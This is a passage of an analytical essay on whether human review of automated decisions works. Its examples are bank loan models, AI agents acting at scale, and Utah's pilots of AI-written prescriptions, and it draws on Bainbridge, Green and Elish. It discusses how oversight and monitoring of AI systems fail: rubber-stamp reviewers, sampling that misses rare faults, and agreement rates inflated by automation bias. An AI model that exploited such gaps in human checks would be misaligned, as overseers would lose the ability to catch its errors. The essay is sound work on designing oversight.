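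The objection is that the extra errors also harm people. An applicant whom the model would have approved, but whom the officer wrongly refuses, loses a loan for the sake of a principle she may not share. Letting applicants choose whether to have a human review would answer much of this objection. The bank could decide automatically and have an officer review any refusal if the applicant asks. That officer might still approve a bad loan, but could not refuse anyone the model had accepted.

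Neither argument supports a reviewer who clicks through files without reading them, because that reviewer doesn't make decisions more accurate or give the applicant a hearing.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft, but much of its argument applies to a bank. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates everything possible. Those same operators must then monitor the machine and handle the hardest cases, which the designer could not work out how to automate.

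They also get less practice, and without regular use, skills fade and knowledge becomes harder to recall. The fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics may be a recent example. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Similarly, a new loan officer who has only seen files with a recommendation attached may never learn to assess one unaided.

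Monitoring the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing research from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A bank that makes its officers type a reason for every decision could have the same problem.

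A company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the person and the computer disagree, it is unclear which answer the company should trust.

Checking a computer's decision is more feasible when the reviewer knows something the computer does not. The clinicians who read knee scans also had the patients' records, which may have helped them to correct the AI. An officer who has spoken to the applicant may likewise have information that the model lacks. An officer who sees only the model's inputs and its score is much closer to the operator Bainbridge described.

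Bainbridge also suggested remedies, including alarms, a short period of manual control in each shift, and practice on simulators. At a bank, officers could decide some applications every week without the model. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it, which is another reason to keep planted errors rare. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in, but a bank that bought a model to save officers' time may be reluctant to pay for that training.

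### Who takes the blame

Green argues that people cannot do the oversight that policies require of them, and that these policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Requiring a reviewer could make it easier for a government agency to adopt a faulty system, because the agency can point to the reviewer as proof that the system is safe. If the system then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer for not catching the error.

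In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about how people promote AI. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how well they treat the environment. They advise asking what effect the person has on the decisions, and whether anyone has evidence of it.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a system fails, the operator nearest to the accident often takes the blame despite having had limited control, and that this protects the reputation of the technology. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

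One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had a little over four minutes to recover. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor more than they steer. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

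In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Volvo, which made the car, had also given it a braking system, but this did not operate while Uber's software was driving.

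A loan officer with 200 files to approve in a morning could end up in the same position. If a newspaper reported a shocking refusal, the bank could reply that an employee had failed to follow the procedure.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. By that reasoning, a reviewer is more likely to be blamed if the evidence was on the screen, even if they had no time to read it. Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability. The bank would normally pay a GDPR fine, but the officer could still lose their job.

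### Replies to the critics

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping, since the Swedish radiologists and the knee-scan clinicians worked well with AI. But other reviewers made things worse, so the evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody should assume a reviewer helps until someone has checked.

The narrower claim is enough to support Green's proposal. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. A bank could make a similar case by testing its officers as well as its model. Public review has no obvious equivalent in a private company, although a regulator could approve the most consequential systems.

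A test before launch can also go out of date. Spatola wants public agencies to check whether their staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. A bank whose officers passed the test in January would need to test them again once they were used to the model.

Another reply is that the critics misunderstand oversight. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that research and the EU's AI Act concentrate on one person facing one machine. Banks says professionals keep their expertise through contact with colleagues, developers and the people they make decisions about. AI can weaken those relationships, because someone with a confident answer on the screen has less reason to ask a colleague. The paper is theoretical, but it suggests inexpensive measures, such as a monthly meeting where loan officers show developers the cases the model got wrong. Officers could still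 judge each file separately before discussing it.

Elish objects to blaming people who had little control. The argument does not support abandoning automation or removing people from it. Elish accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot be. A company can address part of the objection by giving its reviewers the time and authority to act, and the rest by holding managers responsible for what only managers can change.

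Some financial officials seem to lean towards the second course. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

A bank might apply this by making one executive answerable for everything its lending model does, including errors that no officer saw. The executive could retrain the model, hire more officers or switch the system off, so the person responsible would also have control. However, without regular figures on errors, the executive's oversight would be as nominal as that of the officer who clicks "approve". The arrangement also would not give the woman anyone to read her hospital bill, so the bank would still need someone to hear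 appeals.

### Ten thousand actions a day

Even excellent reviewers cannot check every action an AI takes if there are too many. If a company's AI agents took 10,000 actions a day, such as refunds, bookings and emails, and a person needed two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 333 hours. The company would need 42 people working eight hours a day without a break.

If the company had only 20 reviewers, they could check 4,800 actions a day, and the queue would grow by 5,200. The company could then keep its customers waiting or cut each check to 58 seconds.

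The table compares four ways of using people in a hypothetical case where 100 of the 10,000 actions are wrong. In this case, 400 actions are risky enough to need a checkpoint, including 30 of the wrong ones. Forty customers appeal, 10 of them with good reason, and each appeal takes 15 minutes.

| Method | Hours a day | Wrong actions that a person sees | What "timely" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 10,000 actions | 333 | 100 | Before each action takes effect |
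| Check a random 5% afterwards | 17 | 5 on average | Before the same fault affects many more people |
| Approve 400 actions at checkpoints | 13 | 30 | Before a risky action takes effect |
| Hear 40 appeals | 10 | 10 | While the company can still undo the harm |

Seeing a wrong action is not the same as recognising it, so all four methods would correct fewer errors than the table shows.

For approval, the order of events matters more than speed. Baum and Laux count a delayed review as live oversight if it comes before the decision takes effect. A batch of refunds held overnight for a manager's review meets that test, but a check made ten seconds after the money is sent does not.

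Sampling takes longer to find rare faults than common ones. Suppose a fault affects 10 actions a day. A 5% sample would include one of them every two days on average. If reviewers recognised 40% of the errors they saw, the company would take about five days to notice the fault. By then it would have affected about 50 people.

Checkpoints, like those Singapore suggests for agents, use people's time better only if the company has correctly predicted which actions are dangerous. In the example, 70 wrong actions never reach a checkpoint, which may be acceptable if most of them are badly worded emails.

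Appeals take the least reviewer time because customers look for the errors. Green objects that this puts the burden on the person the system has harmed, and that correction can be slow. A refund after a month may be enough for someone who paid a wrong fee, but it is no use to someone who missed a funeral because the agent cancelled their flight by mistake.

Combining the last three methods would take the company about 40 hours a day, roughly an eighth of the time needed to approve everything. People would see at most 45 of the 100 wrong actions, though these could include most of the harmful ones if the checkpoints are well chosen.

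Some actions happen too fast for a human to review. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car braking in an emergency, when nobody can intervene but someone can have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity in advance. They suggest that preset limits may still work for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for other forms of oversight. A company could cap its agents' total refunds at $5,000 a day. This would limit the loss from bad refunds even if no reviewer was at work, though it would not make any individual refund decision fairer.

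### Prescriptions in Utah

A company can also start by having people approve everything and reduce the checks as evidence comes in. Utah is testing this with medical prescriptions. The state's Office of AI Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by its AI, which can choose from eight topical medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI prescribes without prior approval, and a physician reviews its choices each week. In the final stage, a physician checks at least one in ten prescriptions each month.

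"Timely" review therefore means before the patient gets the medicine at first, then within about a week, and then within about a month for a minority of patients. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a week's delay is easier to defend for these treatments than for a heart drug. Patients also check in weekly, and those who do not improve go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These check-ins give the company another way to find errors, at least those that show on the skin.

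John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI should not practise medicine on its own, and doubted that it could meet the high standards that apply to people. The first two stages will provide less evidence than they might seem to. If the AI were wrong for 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in the first 100. By the same reasoning, 500 patients without an error would rule out only error rates above about 0.6%, and only if the physicians noticed every mistake.

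Automation bias could also distort the evidence used to decide when human review can be reduced. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a medical AI system ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before it moves to lighter monitoring. A physician who tends to accept whatever the AI proposes will produce a high agreement rate, so the state could reduce review even though the physician had not properly checked the AI's proposals. The agreement rate would be a better measure if physicians chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

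Utah has already tightened the conditions for an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Doctronic could at first qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a list of 190 medicines, so the threshold was an average of little more than one prescription per medicine. Doctronic must now reach 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, which is how Becker's had described the rule in January.

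In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met with the board before its own pilot won approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

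This partly follows Green's proposal. State officials approve the benchmarks before a pilot starts, with advice from clinicians, and publish the agreement. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests are evidence about the AI, but Green also asks for evidence about the people who check it.

Utah requires every prescription to carry the name of a licensed physician, who remains responsible for it. The company must also have insurance or cover the risk itself, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The company's obligations make it harder to leave a physician with all the blame, but they do not remove the problem that Elish describes. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in one month of the final stage and a physician checks 100, the other 900 still carry a physician's name.
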